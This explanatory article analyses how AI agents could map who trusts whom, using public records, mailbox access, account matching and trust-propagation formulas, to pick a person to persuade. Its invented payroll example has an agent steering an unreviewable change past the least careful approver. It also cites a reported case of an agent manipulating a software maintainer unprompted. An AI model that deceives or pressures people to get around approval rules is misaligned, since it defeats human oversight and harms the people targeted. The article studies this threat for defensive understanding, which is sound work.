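# How AI agents could use relationship graphs to choose whom to persuade

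## What it means to choose a person by whom they trust

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, email or a code editor. Some tasks stall until a person does something, such as approving a request, handing over a password, paying a bill or running an errand. The agent then has to choose whom to ask, and it could do so by working out who trusts whom. If it then deceives or pressures that person into acting against their own interest, it is doing social engineering, the security term for attacks that exploit people instead of software flaws. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes a definition in which the attacker associates with someone "to gain confidence and trust" and so obtains information, access or money.

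At an invented company, an agent has written a change to the payroll software that goes live only when one employee approves it. Ines, Tomas and Ruth can each approve it, and all three work with a project lead, Halvard. Ines approves nearly anything Halvard wants, often after a glance. Tomas takes Halvard's word on deadlines but reads the code himself. Ruth reads every line no matter who sent it, and she has been wary of Halvard since a bad release in the spring. The agent can see the company's chat and its record of past approvals. It should probably go to Ruth for a good review. But if the change would fail a close reading, the agent's best chance of getting it approved is to ask Ines and mention Halvard in the request.

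### Trust has a direction

The agent has pieced together a relationship graph, a record of people (the nodes) and the relationships between them (the edges). An edge can have a direction and a strength. The relevant edges here run from each approver to Halvard, and their strengths, invented for this example, might be 0.9 from Ines, 0.5 from Tomas and 0.1 from Ruth. They represent directed trust, which is one person's readiness to act on another's word, whether or not the other person returns it. Halvard may think Ruth is his best reviewer and trust her at 0.9. That would greatly help an agent that wanted to get something past Halvard, but not one that wanted to use Halvard's name to get something past Ruth.

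*LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists asymmetry as one of several properties of trust in graphs of this kind. Another is that two people can trust the same third person to different degrees. Trust also changes with each new dealing and usually fades without any, so an edge describes trust at a particular time. Under some conditions, trust can pass through an intermediary. If Ines trusts Halvard, and Halvard trusts a contractor she has never met, she may take the contractor's word to some extent. An agent therefore does not always need a direct edge to the person it wants to persuade.

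A single number per edge is still crude, because people seldom trust each other in everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin's formula, "A trusts B to do X". Tomas's 0.5 combines a high number for deadlines and a low one for code, and an agent that used the average would misjudge him on both. Trust is also specific online. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) notes that a user might take professional advice from someone on LinkedIn but not financial advice from someone on Instagram.

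Song and Barber also cite a definition from psychology, in which trust is a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects well of the other person. This explains why trust is worth exploiting. The encyclopedia entry adds that past some point, the more someone monitors another person, the less they trust them. In code review, Ruth reads every line and so trusts almost nobody, while Ines trusts a great deal. Ines's trust is separate from Halvard's trustworthiness, and she may be right to trust him, since he may be honest and competent. The attack works even if he is, because the request that bears his name did not come from him.

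Closeness also differs from trust, though the two often go together. Tie strength means how close two people are, judged by contact, intimacy and shared acquaintances. Ines could have lunch every day with a friend in marketing and still give that friend no say over payroll code. A new hire who has met Halvard only twice might do whatever he asks.

### Whom to ask and what to say

An agent or attacker first chooses a target, the person it will try to persuade, and then fits the message to that person. The first step is called target selection and the second is called tailoring. Researchers studying AI and spear phishing, in which a deceptive message is written for one particular recipient, have mostly measured tailoring.

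Some made-up figures show why the difference matters. Suppose these are the chances that each approver says yes to a generic request and to one that the agent has tailored to them:

| Approver | Generic request | Tailored request |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 30% | 45% |
| Tomas | 15% | 25% |
| Ruth | 3% | 5% |
| Average | 16% | 25% |

A researcher who sends both kinds of message to people picked without regard to trust sees only the bottom row, and correctly reports that tailoring raised approvals by nine points. But an agent that sends the generic message to Ines gets 30%, which is 14 points more than it would get by sending that message to an approver picked at random, and also more than the tailored message would get from a random approver. An agent that sends her the tailored message gets 45%. In practice, choosing by trust could be worth much less than this, especially if the agent has misread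 Ines. Still, an experiment that only compares messages, however well run, doesn't measure the value of choosing who receives them.

The literature focuses heavily on the content of messages rather than the choice of recipients. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 56 papers on phishing text produced by large language models, the kind of AI model on which most agents run. They sorted the methods into nine stages, all of which concern how the text is produced. Even the stage that uses a recipient's social media profile starts with a recipient someone has already chosen. The review covers message content by design, so it cannot prove that nobody studies selection, but it does suggest where researchers have put their effort. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) is typical in that it varies how much workplace detail a message contains.

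Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, separate the choice of whom to target from the choice of what to write. They describe malware on an infected computer that uses a language model to pick likely targets among the owner's contacts, such as people over whom the owner has authority, and then writes to them in the owner's style. Existing attacks choose targets much more crudely, for instance from the list of recent contacts. Carlini and colleagues did not test this attack because they saw no easy way to do so both realistically and ethically. That difficulty may partly explain why target selection has been studied less, since it is much harder to get ethical approval to map whom volunteers trust and exploit that trust than to show them two versions of an email.

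### Three uses of a trusted person

Halvard is the trusted person, whose name, account or endorsement influences the target. An agent could use him in three ways, which differ in what the agent has to do and in what happens when Ines checks.

The agent could pretend to be Halvard. *Social Engineering* (2026), a page in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes impersonation as posing as a known sender, such as an executive, a colleague or a supplier, to exploit trust that already exists. This takes little effort because the real Halvard doesn't have to be involved, but Ines can uncover it by walking over to his desk and asking him.

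The agent could persuade the real Halvard to make the request himself, or it could take over his account. Phishing sent from a hijacked account of a real colleague or contact is called lateral phishing. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Internal Spearphishing* page, attackers do this because colleagues trust an internal account and are more likely to fall for the message. MITRE D3FEND's *Email Accounts* page adds the condition that the recipient has a relationship with the account's owner or at least knows of them. Hijacking the account of a stranger in another division might therefore do little to help the agent persuade Ines.

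If Ines phones Halvard to check the request, the call will expose a hijacked account, because he will say he sent nothing. But if the agent has persuaded him, he will sincerely ask her to approve it. Either way, Halvard has become a target himself, and the agent has a second choice to make. Attackers already make choices of this sort; MITRE ATT&CK's *Compromise Accounts* (2020) page mentions decisions about which accounts to compromise to further an operation. An agent with a relationship graph would look for a way to reach Halvard through the people he trusts, which leads it to Ruth, the hardest of the three to fool.

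The agent could also write under its own name and claim that Halvard has seen the proposed change and is happy with it. It may have made this up, or it may be quoting what he really said about last week's version to support this week's, which is harder to call a lie but has much the same effect. An agent can also invent the endorsers. False identities used to make support look independent are called sockpuppets, and a few of them agreeing with each other under a proposed change can look like a consensus.

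### Why an agent would need people

Software that can write code and send email still needs Ines, because the company wrote its approval rule so that software alone could not satisfy it. Many other actions also go through a person, such as a help desk worker resetting a password or an accounts clerk releasing a payment. A contract generally needs a party whom the law recognises, and an AI model is not one. Physical tasks, such as plugging in a device or opening a door, need a person too. Some agents have their own accounts and payment cards, but they need a person for anything beyond the limits somebody set.

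Targets are often not senior. *Social Engineering in Cybersecurity* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) counts anyone who can help towards the attacker's goal as a potential target, and lists new employees, receptionists, security guards and executive assistants as typical ones, alongside managers and system administrators. MITRE ATT&CK likewise notes that impersonation campaigns often target people whose job or access lets them carry out what the attacker wants. In the payroll case, the agent first lists the people who can approve the change, which includes Ines but not the friend in marketing, and then ranks them by trust.

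### With and without a criminal

The agent may be working for a criminal who wants a back door in the payroll system. Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers have so far had to choose between careful work on one valuable victim and the same crude attack on millions. The careful work took hours of human time, which has protected most ordinary people from attacks aimed at them personally. If a language model does the reading and sorting, the work takes less human time. The agent can also search a large pool of people and drop anyone who looks difficult.

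The other possibility is that an agent manipulates someone without being told to, while doing ordinary work. Suppose a manager tells the agent to get the payroll change live by Friday, the reviewers are slow, and the agent treats the approval rule as an obstacle to finishing the task. Something close to this happened in a 2026 test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent with no instruction to deceive tried and failed to manipulate a software maintainer. An agent of this kind usually has few people to choose from, perhaps only the three approvers. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can help when a criminal gives the orders, but it doesn't help here because the manager's request is an ordinary one.

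This is not sharply different from normal office life, where people learn which colleague signs things quickly and take their forms to that colleague. But choosing a person this way can do harm even when the message is honest. Suppose the agent sends Ines a truthful request, mentions Halvard only where he is involved, and picks her because she rarely reads the code. It has not deceived or pressured anyone, so the usual definitions of social engineering do not cover what it did. Yet the company believes that a second person has examined its payroll software, when no one has.

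### Four steps from graph to request

The threat has four steps. First, the agent finds relationships in the work systems it can read or through open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is information from publicly available sources. Second, it estimates who trusts whom on the matter at hand, and how strongly, and adds this to the graph as the direction and strength of each edge. Third, it chooses a target, a person the target trusts, and a way to use that person. Fourth, it approaches the target, and any tailoring happens in this step.

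Standard accounts of social engineering don't treat choosing a target as a separate step. The four-stage model in *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) begins with an investigation to learn enough about a target to make the attack convincing, so somebody has already picked the target. The attack cycle that Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw includes discovering targets, but only as one of several uses of gathered information. Choosing deserves its own step because a bad choice can endanger the whole operation. Carlini and colleagues point out that a single contact who sees through the trick may warn the person whose account it came from, and so expose the attack.

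The steps can also fail separately. An agent might correctly learn from chat logs that Ines and Halvard talk every day. If Ines is mostly telling Halvard he is wrong, the agent has found a real relationship but misjudged who trusts whom.

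## Finding out who knows whom

Much of a relationship graph is already public. An outsider who wants to know whom Ines works with can find her job title and her manager's name on the staff page. A professional network lists her connections, and an old conference programme shows that Tomas and Halvard gave a talk together. If the company develops some of its code in the open, the review history shows who approved whose changes, when, and after how many comments.

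These records vary in how strongly they suggest a relationship. Declared links, such as Facebook friends and LinkedIn connections, take one click to make, and people seldom remove them after losing touch. Co-authors almost certainly know each other if their paper has only a few authors, but two people on a thousand-author paper may never have met. Staff pages show the official hierarchy, which may not match how decisions are made. Public replies may go in only one direction, since Tomas may answer everything Halvard posts and never hear back. For an agent that wants something approved, code reviews are probably the best of these sources, because they record people approving each other's work, which is what the agent needs someone to do.

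Public records also miss people in a way that isn't random, because those who never post, publish or speak at conferences barely appear in them. Half the department could go to Ruth for advice, and she could still appear from outside to have no colleagues.

### The view from inside

An agent that works for a company often starts with access that an outsider would have to steal, because it needs to read employees' email to help with it. *Beyond Data Privacy* lists the spread of language models into everyday software among the trends that raise privacy risks. It also notes that people confide in chatbots to get advice, so their conversation histories contain personal details. For example, an employee who asks an assistant to soften an angry reply to a colleague gives it information about that colleague that isn't on any staff page.

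The outsider may know only that Ines and Halvard share an employer and connected on LinkedIn in 2021. The agent can read the company's chat. To use invented numbers, it might find 212 messages between the two last quarter and 31 requests for approval, of which Ines granted 30, mostly within five minutes. It can also read the thread in which Ruth criticized the spring release to Halvard. Public records contain very little about such conflicts because colleagues mostly quarrel in private.

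A mailbox also holds evidence about many relationships that don't include its owner. A thread among *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a thread among six colleagues is evidence about 15 pairs, only five of which include the owner. The evidence gets weaker as the group grows. An announcement sent to 400 people yields 79,800 pairs of recipients, most of whom have probably never spoken, so an agent that counted each pair as a relationship would wrongly conclude that all 400 people know each other.

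The inside view is also biased. An agent with access to Ines's mailbox can see what Halvard writes to her but not what he writes to Ruth, so Ines will look central to the company even if she isn't.

### A few friends among the staff

*The Security of Organizations and Individuals in Online Social Networks* (Elyashar, 2016) measured what an attacker gains from a little access. The thesis used socialbots, programs that run social network accounts and pose as people. Its first study, originally published in 2012, examined three technology companies on Facebook, each with thousands of employees.

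Elyashar first used a Facebook account with no friends to collect what any user could see, which included the people who listed each company as their employer and the friendships among them. For each company, a socialbot then sent friend requests to staff, and about half accepted. Elyashar then collected the same kind of information from the socialbot's account.

| Company | Staff who accepted | Employees found, before and after | Links found, before and after |
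|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 of 126 | 309 and 330 (+6.8%) | 1,859 and 2,199 (+18.3%) |
| Second | 60 of 107 | 413 and 469 (+13.6%) | 3,536 and 3,831 (+8.3%) |
| Third | 25 of 56 | 1,484 and 1,675 (+12.9%) | 19,484 and 23,823 (+22.3%) |

The thesis reports that by making friends, the socialbots found up to 13.55% more employees and up to 22.27% more informal links (social ties rather than formal reporting lines) than an account without friends. The two maximums come from different companies. The account without friends could also see most of what the socialbots found, so most of the graph was already public.

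That margin had little to do with the number of friends. At the third company, 25 accepted requests brought in 4,339 new links, or about 174 per friend. At the other two, each friend brought in five or six. The number of new links a friend brings in probably depends on how many colleagues that friend has listed and on those colleagues' privacy settings.

The percentages may overstate what the friend requests revealed, because Elyashar compared a collection made before the requests with one made after them, and so also counted friendships that staff formed in the meantime. The percentages may also be out of date, since Facebook's settings and its users' habits have changed since 2012. But either person in a relationship can still reveal it, which is why partial access works.

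Suppose Ruth hides her friends list and doesn't name her employer, while Ines lets friends see hers. Once Ines accepts a stranger's request, the stranger can see that Ines and Ruth are friends, and Ruth has no say in it. If Tomas's list includes Ruth too, the stranger can guess where she works, because people who work together tend to be friends. Elyashar's collection program relied on the same tendency.

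Ruth's privacy therefore depends on her least careful friend. If 20 colleagues list her and each independently has a 5% chance of accepting a stranger's request, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At the acceptance rates Elyashar saw, a handful of colleagues would be enough to make this likely. Similarly, an AI agent that reads Ines's mailbox can see everyone who has written to her, including people who would never have let it read theirs.

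### Two records, one person

An agent that draws on several sources has to decide which records belong to the same person. This is called identity resolution. For example, a staff page may list a Tomas Berg, while a T. Berg reviews code for an open-source project. The two records could refer to the same person or to different people.

Suppose the two Tomases are different people, and the agent merges them. The first has 30 contacts at the payroll company, and the second has 40 at a bank. The merged Tomas appears to link each of the 30 to each of the 40, which makes 1,200 routes from the company to the bank through a person who doesn't exist. An agent looking for someone to introduce it to the bank would pick Tomas. The mistake also affects how the agent ranks people who have met neither man. Halvard might be the company's best link to the bank, but he now looks less important than Tomas.

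The opposite error is to treat one person as two. If the agent doesn't connect Halvard's work account with his private one, it sees two moderately connected people and misses the route through both. This is less dangerous for the people in the graph, since it mostly hides relationships instead of inventing them.

Small error rates also compound as the agent links more people. If it identifies each person correctly 90% of the time, both ends of a relationship are right 81% of the time, and all three people in a chain are right 73% of the time. At 99%, these figures are 98% and 97%. The calculation assumes errors are independent, which is too optimistic if the agent uses shared contacts as evidence that two records match. After one wrong merge, the false contacts make the next wrong merge look better supported. At least one real agent has mistaken unrelated developers for part of its task.

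### How well language models match accounts

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurements of identity resolution by language models. It reports recall, the share of existing matches that the system finds, and precision, the share of the system's guesses that are right. A system that guesses only when it is very sure has high precision and low recall.

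In one test, researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess on nearly all the others, which gives a recall of 67% at 90% precision. Each attempt cost one to four dollars. The rules for removing identifiers allowed the names of people connected to the user to remain, on the grounds that these names alone could not identify the user. Relationships may therefore have helped the agent, but the researchers did not measure how much. They also cite Narayanan and Shmatikov, who had earlier re-identified people from the pattern of their connections.

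A second, larger test matched accounts in the opposite direction, from 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set for 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the matching accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. At 90% precision, the share the system found fell only from 68% to 55% as the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000.

Results were much worse when people had revealed little. Lermen and colleagues took Reddit users who discuss films, split each user's activity into two artificial accounts, and tried to match the accounts. At 99% precision, the system matched 2.8% of users. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users whose two accounts had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

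All these people had a match to find, which is a favourable assumption. On the open web, many have no second account at all, and a system may assign them one anyway. The paper gives a formula for the effect:

precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Here *π* is the share of people who have a match. Among those people, the system gets a share *T* right and gives a share *M* the wrong match. Among people who have no match, it reports a false one for a share *F*. Suppose *T* is 50%, *M* is 3% and *F* is 5%. If everybody has a match, precision is 94%. If only one person in ten has a match, precision drops to 51%, even though *T*, *M* and *F* are unchanged. An agent that relied on the first figure in the second case would add far more wrong matches to its graph than it expected.

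Lermen and colleagues estimate from their measured error rates that a system with a more cautious threshold could keep 90% precision and still find about 9% of matches when only one person in 10,000 has one. Such estimates vary a lot when matches are that rare. They also concede that people who link their accounts in public are easier to find than people who are trying to hide, so recall on truly pseudonymous accounts is probably lower. Their test closest to realistic conditions used partly redacted interviews with scientists. Of 33 scientists, the agent identified nine correctly and named two wrongly, as far as the researchers could tell from manual checks.

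### Inferring what people leave out

A graph is more useful to an agent if it also records what each person does. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that reads a user's posts and infers personal details from them. It inferred something about one Reddit user's height, for example, from a worry about fitting into a small car. It produced an average of 86 details per person for 250 active Reddit users, fewer than 5% of whom had disclosed an explicit identifier.

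Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of these details. The system had given about 98% of them a high confidence score, and the researchers agreed with all of those. They had no independent record of the users' lives, so they could judge only whether the posts supported each inference. Their test on 300 synthetic users is a better guide to accuracy, because those users' attributes were known in advance. With GPT-5, AutoProfiler got occupation right 97.5% of the time, location 89.7%, age 84.8% and income 78.9%. Occupation was the easiest to infer, and it matters most to an agent that is listing who can approve a payment. On real Twitter accounts, the same model got about 89% to 91% of details right, although some of the accounts belonged to public figures who may have appeared in its training data.

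Du and colleagues also replaced a tenth of each synthetic user's comments with other people's, which resembles a mild case of merging two people by mistake. Accuracy dropped only slightly. A person's occupation usually shows in many posts, so a few stray ones don't matter much. Inferences about relationships are more easily wrong, because the evidence that two people know each other may be a single exchange. If that exchange belongs to somebody else, the inferred relationship is false.

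Neither study tested whether a model could correctly list a person's contacts, so their figures don't measure how accurate a relationship graph would be. The same is true of the phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues that Lermen and colleagues cite, in which agents built comprehensive profiles of 88% of targets. Newer models are now available and would probably score higher on all these tests.

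Language models have made profiling people faster and cheaper more than they have expanded what a skilled investigator could find out. AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds and 59 cents to profile a Twitter user with GPT-4, where a person would need roughly an hour. At those rates, profiling a company's 300 employees would take a person about two months of full-time work, or cost an attacker less than $200 in model fees. Lermen and colleagues similarly note that a skilled investigator could have used the same clues to match accounts.

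### What attackers have used models for

Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on the misuse of AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks how attackers misuse Google's Gemini models, and the February 2026 issue of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes four groups that used AI to research people or organisations in late 2025.

| Group | What it used AI for | What Google saw afterwards |
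|---|---|---|
| UNC6418, of unknown origin | Seeking particular email addresses and account credentials | Phishing of all those accounts soon after |
| Temp.HEX, based in China | Compiling details on individuals, some in Pakistan, and on the structure of separatist organisations | No direct targeting from this research, but similar targets in Pakistan soon joined the group's campaign |
| APT42, backed by Iran | Finding official email addresses and researching possible business partners, to have a believable reason for writing | No specific outcome reported |
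| UNC2970, backed by North Korea | Profiling valuable targets, and mapping job roles and salaries at defence and security companies | No specific outcome reported |

UNC6418 is the clearest case of research leading to an attack. APT42 came closest to exploiting a relationship, since the target is likely to trust a business partner's name. But Google calls the partners "potential", so the group may have been looking for a relationship it could invent.

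The February issue also states that language models can help attackers identify decision-makers and map hierarchies. The May issue of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Google had since seen attackers ask models for detailed hierarchies of particular departments at large companies, especially finance, internal security and human resources, and for those companies' relationships with outside firms. Google adds that attackers can use this information to write better phishing messages to people with administrative rights or access to sensitive data. That is a fair inference, but Google does not say which attacks followed or whether the models' answers were correct, and a model can easily produce an organisation chart that is out of date.

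These cases involve names, roles and business ties, but not working out who trusts whom. Lermen and colleagues warn that hostile groups could use models to find important employees and build a rapport with them online. This prediction is plausible given what UNC2970 was already doing with job roles.

AI companies also see only part of what happens, because an attacker who runs an open model on a private computer sends no requests to Google. The attacker may lose little quality by doing so. When Du and colleagues tested whether inferred details were enough to identify well-known Twitter users, the open model Llama 3 reached 86% accuracy, compared with 92% for GPT-4.

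Attackers are also handing more of the work to agents. In September, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported that criminals and state-sponsored groups increasingly use AI to automate and scale up their attacks. The November issue of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) opens by describing attackers' move from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents. In a case from the May issue, a group with suspected links to China used an agent to attack a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agent's memory stored findings about the victims' exposed computer systems as a graph and tracked how they changed over time. The same kind of memory could store employees and their relationships, but this case is no evidence that anyone has tried that.

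## Estimating who trusts whom

A relationship graph may show that Ines and Halvard are connected without showing whether she would act on what he tells her. Researchers have tried for more than twenty years to estimate such qualities of a relationship, and have had much more success with closeness than with trust.

### Why a link is not trust

For *Predicting Tie Strength With Social Media*, Gilbert and Karahalios (2009) asked 35 people, mostly students and staff at the University of Illinois, to rate their Facebook friendships on scales from 0 to 1. One participant gave 0.85 to a professor whose class they had helped to teach, partly because she still remembered their name. A professor with hundreds of former students might well have given a lower number in return. Facebook records the friendship as a single link with no direction, so the link would not show this difference.

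How much the participants could count on a friend also depended on what they needed. They said how they would feel about asking each friend for a $100 loan and how helpful that friend would be in a job search. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.40. A friend who would lend money may be no help in finding work, so an agent that knows two people are close still has to find out what kinds of help one would give the other.

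Hardin's formula, "A trusts B to do X", covers two people and an action. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory by Castelfranchi and Falcone that adds the goal the action serves. An edge from Ines to Halvard in a relationship graph records only the two people.

People also act on someone's word because of rank. An accounts clerk may pay an invoice on the finance director's instruction even if the two have never spoken. Email traffic gives some evidence of rank. *Email as Spectroscopy*, a study of HP Labs, found that a map drawn only from email traffic somewhat resembled the official hierarchy. But being well connected is a poor guide to who is in charge. *Network Analysis with the Enron Email Corpus* (2014) ranked employees of the collapsed energy company Enron by several measures of how central they were in its email. Only two of the main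 executives appeared in any of the top-ten lists, and on one measure most of the top ten were lawyers.

Estimates of rank can be checked against organisation charts, but companies keep no such record of who trusts whom. *Author Commitment and Social Power* (2018), for example, uses Enron's organisation charts, which show who outranked whom for 13,724 pairs of employees.

### Predicting closeness

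Gilbert and Karahalios tested whether Facebook data could predict how strong participants rated their friendships. For 2,184 friendships, a script collected more than 70 variables, such as the days since the pair last communicated, the number of words they had exchanged, their mutual friends, the photos they appeared in together and the difference in their education. The model was mostly a weighted sum of these variables. Its predictions differed from the participants' ratings by 0.1 on average, and it sorted friends into strong and weak ties with 87.2% accuracy.

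The researchers calculated those figures from the same friendships they used to fit the model. They argued that such a constrained model needed no separate test data, but it would probably do somewhat worse on new people. The sample was also small and came from one university.

The model's largest errors are more informative than its average error. One participant rated an old school friend 0.96, but the model predicted 0.47 because the two mostly kept in touch by phone, email and instant messages. Another rated someone they barely knew 0, but the model predicted 0.44, apparently because the two had dozens of mutual friends. An agent that reads a company's chat could similarly underestimate the tie between two colleagues who rarely write to each other because they share a desk. More messages don't always mean a closer tie, either. In this data, long private threads went with weaker ties,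 perhaps because close friends need fewer words to settle something.

In *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013) took about 1.3 million Facebook users who had named a spouse or partner and tried to identify that person among each user's friends, using only the pattern of friendships. Choosing the friend who had the most mutual friends with the user was right only 24.7% of the time. Old classmates all know each other, so any one of them shares many friends with the user without being especially close.

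Backstrom and Kleinberg's alternative, dispersion, measures how far a friend's mutual friends with the user come from separate parts of the user's life. For a user *u* and a friend *v*, it is

disp(*u*, *v*) = Σ *d*(*s*, *t*)

where the sum runs over all pairs *s*, *t* of their mutual friends. The value of *d* is 1 if *s* and *t* are not friends and have no friend in common among *u*'s friends, leaving *v* aside. Otherwise it is 0.

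Suppose Ines has eight friends on Facebook. Five are old classmates who are all friends with each other. The other three are her husband Emil, her sister and Halvard. Emil is friends with the sister, with Halvard and with two of the classmates, Anna and Petra. There are no other friendships among the eight.

| Friend of Ines | Mutual friends | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Petra | 5 each | 0 |
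| The other three classmates | 4 each | 0 |
| Emil | 4 | 5 |
| Her sister | 1 | 0 |
| Halvard | 1 | 0 |

Emil and Ines have four mutual friends, who make six pairs. Anna and Petra know each other, so their pair doesn't count toward dispersion. The other five pairs do, because each is connected only through Ines and Emil. Counting mutual friends would identify Anna or Petra as the most important person in Ines's life, whereas dispersion correctly identifies Emil.

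On the real data, dividing dispersion by the number of mutual friends identified the partner 48.0% of the time. Repeating the calculation with more weight on mutual friends who themselves scored highly raised this to 50.6% (60.7% for married users). Adding data on messages, photos and profile views raised accuracy to 70.5%. Every user had at least 50 friends, so a random guess would have been right at most 2% of the time.

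These results depend on knowing that a partner exists. When Backstrom and Kleinberg tried to predict from the network whether a user was in a relationship, they were right 61.6% of the time, compared with 59.8% for always giving the more common answer. The method ranks someone first even if the user is single. An agent looking for the person Ines trusts most on payroll code would have the same problem, and in this example it would also pick the wrong person, because Halvard scores zero even though Ines approves nearly anything he wants.

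### Extending stated trust to new pairs

Some websites ask users whom they trust. On Epinions, a product review site, users could label each other as trusted or distrusted. In *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004) used these labels to predict trust between users who had not labeled each other.

Suppose the payroll company has a similar feature. Ines has marked Halvard as trusted. Tomas has marked Halvard and a contractor, Noor, and Halvard has marked Noor. The matrix *B* records these statements, with a 1 where the person in the row trusts the person in the column:

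| *B* | Ines | Tomas | Halvard | Noor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tomas | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Halvard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guha and colleagues combine four kinds of inference from such a matrix. *B*ᵀ is *B* with its rows and columns swapped, so it records who is trusted by whom.

| Method | Matrix | What it suggests about Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Direct propagation | *B* | She trusts Halvard, who trusts Noor, so she may trust Noor |
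| Co-citation | *B*ᵀ*B* | Tomas trusts both Halvard and Noor, so Ines, who trusts Halvard, may trust Noor as well |
| Transposed trust | *B*ᵀ | Tomas trusts Halvard, so Halvard may trust him back, and Ines may follow Halvard |
| Trust coupling | *BB*ᵀ | Halvard and Tomas both trust Noor, so Ines's trust in Halvard may extend to Tomas |

A weighted sum puts them together:

*C* = *a*₁*B* + *a*₂*B*ᵀ*B* + *a*₃*B*ᵀ + *a*₄*BB*ᵀ

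With the weights that Guha and colleagues used, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the example gives:

| *C* | Ines | Tomas | Halvard | Noor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Tomas | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Halvard | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Noor | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

*C* describes how trust spreads in one step, and multiplying *B* by *C* gives the new estimates. Ines trusts only Halvard, so her row of *BC* is Halvard's row of *C*: 0.1 for Ines, 0.2 for Tomas, 0.9 for Halvard and 0.8 for Noor. Direct propagation and co-citation each contribute half of Noor's 0.8, while transposed trust and coupling each contribute half of Tomas's 0.2.

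The scores rank people and are not probabilities, so they can exceed 1, as Tomas's score of 1.6 for Noor does. Noor's row of *BC* is all zeros because she has marked nobody, which leaves the method nothing to extend. A zero in *B* is also ambiguous, since it could mean distrust or no opinion.

Guha and colleagues had 841,372 statements about trust and distrust among 131,829 Epinions users. They hid 3,250 of these, one at a time, and tried to predict each from the rest, using 81 variants of the method. The best variant was wrong 6.4% of the time, but always answering "trust" would have been wrong only 15% of the time, because 85% of the statements expressed trust. On a subset with equal numbers of trust and distrust statements, the best variant was wrong 14.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

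That variant also used stated distrust, by discounting the opinions of people whom a user distrusted. The variants that spread trust alone and applied one site-wide cut-off to the scores did no better than chance on the balanced subset. This is a problem for an agent inside a company, where people seldom say whom they distrust. The test was also easier than the agent's problem because each hidden statement concerned someone the user had judged, whereas Ines may have no view of Noor. And marking a reviewer as trusted on Epinions carries no risk, while approving a change to the payroll software on someone's word could do great harm.

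### Is trust transitive?

Direct propagation assumes that trust is at least partly transitive, meaning that it passes along a chain like the one from Ines through Halvard to Noor. Guha and colleagues thought it clear that Ines should at least view Noor somewhat more positively. The assumption is reasonable because people often rely on recommendations when they choose a plumber or hire a colleague.

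The accuracy of these predictions does not establish that trust is transitive. Co-citation relies on people who agree about one person also agreeing about another, which doesn't require transitivity. On the balanced subset, with the other settings as in the best variant, co-citation alone was wrong 15.9% of the time and direct propagation alone 16.2%. Guha and colleagues had expected direct propagation to be much more accurate. The similar error rates suggest that shared taste could explain much of what looks like trust passing along a chain.

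Another objection is that trust is limited to particular subjects. Ines may trust Halvard to write good code but not to judge people. His opinion of Noor then gives her little reason to trust Noor, however much she trusts his code. Even if she values his judgement of people, he may trust Noor with the database but not with anything Ines cares about. His trust in Noor also can't influence Ines unless she knows about it, and an agent that has read Halvard's messages may know about it when she doesn't.

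Two people who are both close to a third aren't necessarily close to each other either. Gilbert and Karahalios give the example of a best friend's beloved cousin, who may be no friend at all. They also quote the sociologist Mark Granovetter's argument that if someone has strong ties to two people who know of each other, anything less than a positive tie between those two creates a psychological strain. This implies some pressure for a person's close friends to become friends with each other, but gives little reason to expect the same of colleagues who merely work together.

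Distrust is even harder to estimate. Suppose Ruth distrusts Halvard, and Halvard distrusts Noor. Ruth might conclude that anyone Halvard distrusts is probably fine. Or she might think that if even Halvard distrusts Noor, Noor must be really bad. Guha and colleagues find both conclusions defensible. Scoring distrust as a negative number and multiplying the two scores gives the first answer, but around some closed loops of trust and distrust, the same calculation implies that people distrust themselves.

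Trust probably passes through an intermediary when the subject stays the same and the first person both values the intermediary's judgement on it and knows what that judgement is. A graph that stores each relationship as a single number doesn't record any of these conditions.

### What language models infer from messages

An agent with access to messages can read what people write to each other instead of relying on the pattern of links. Software could do some of this before today's language models. Choi, Varga and colleagues (2020), in *Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships*, trained detectors for ten aspects of relationships and ran them on messages that included 290,000 Enron emails. *Multidimensional Tie Strength and Economic Development* (2022), which uses the same method, lists trust among the aspects a message can express. But a message that expresses trust may not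 show that the writer has it, since someone who writes "I trust you'll sort this out" may still check the work afterwards.

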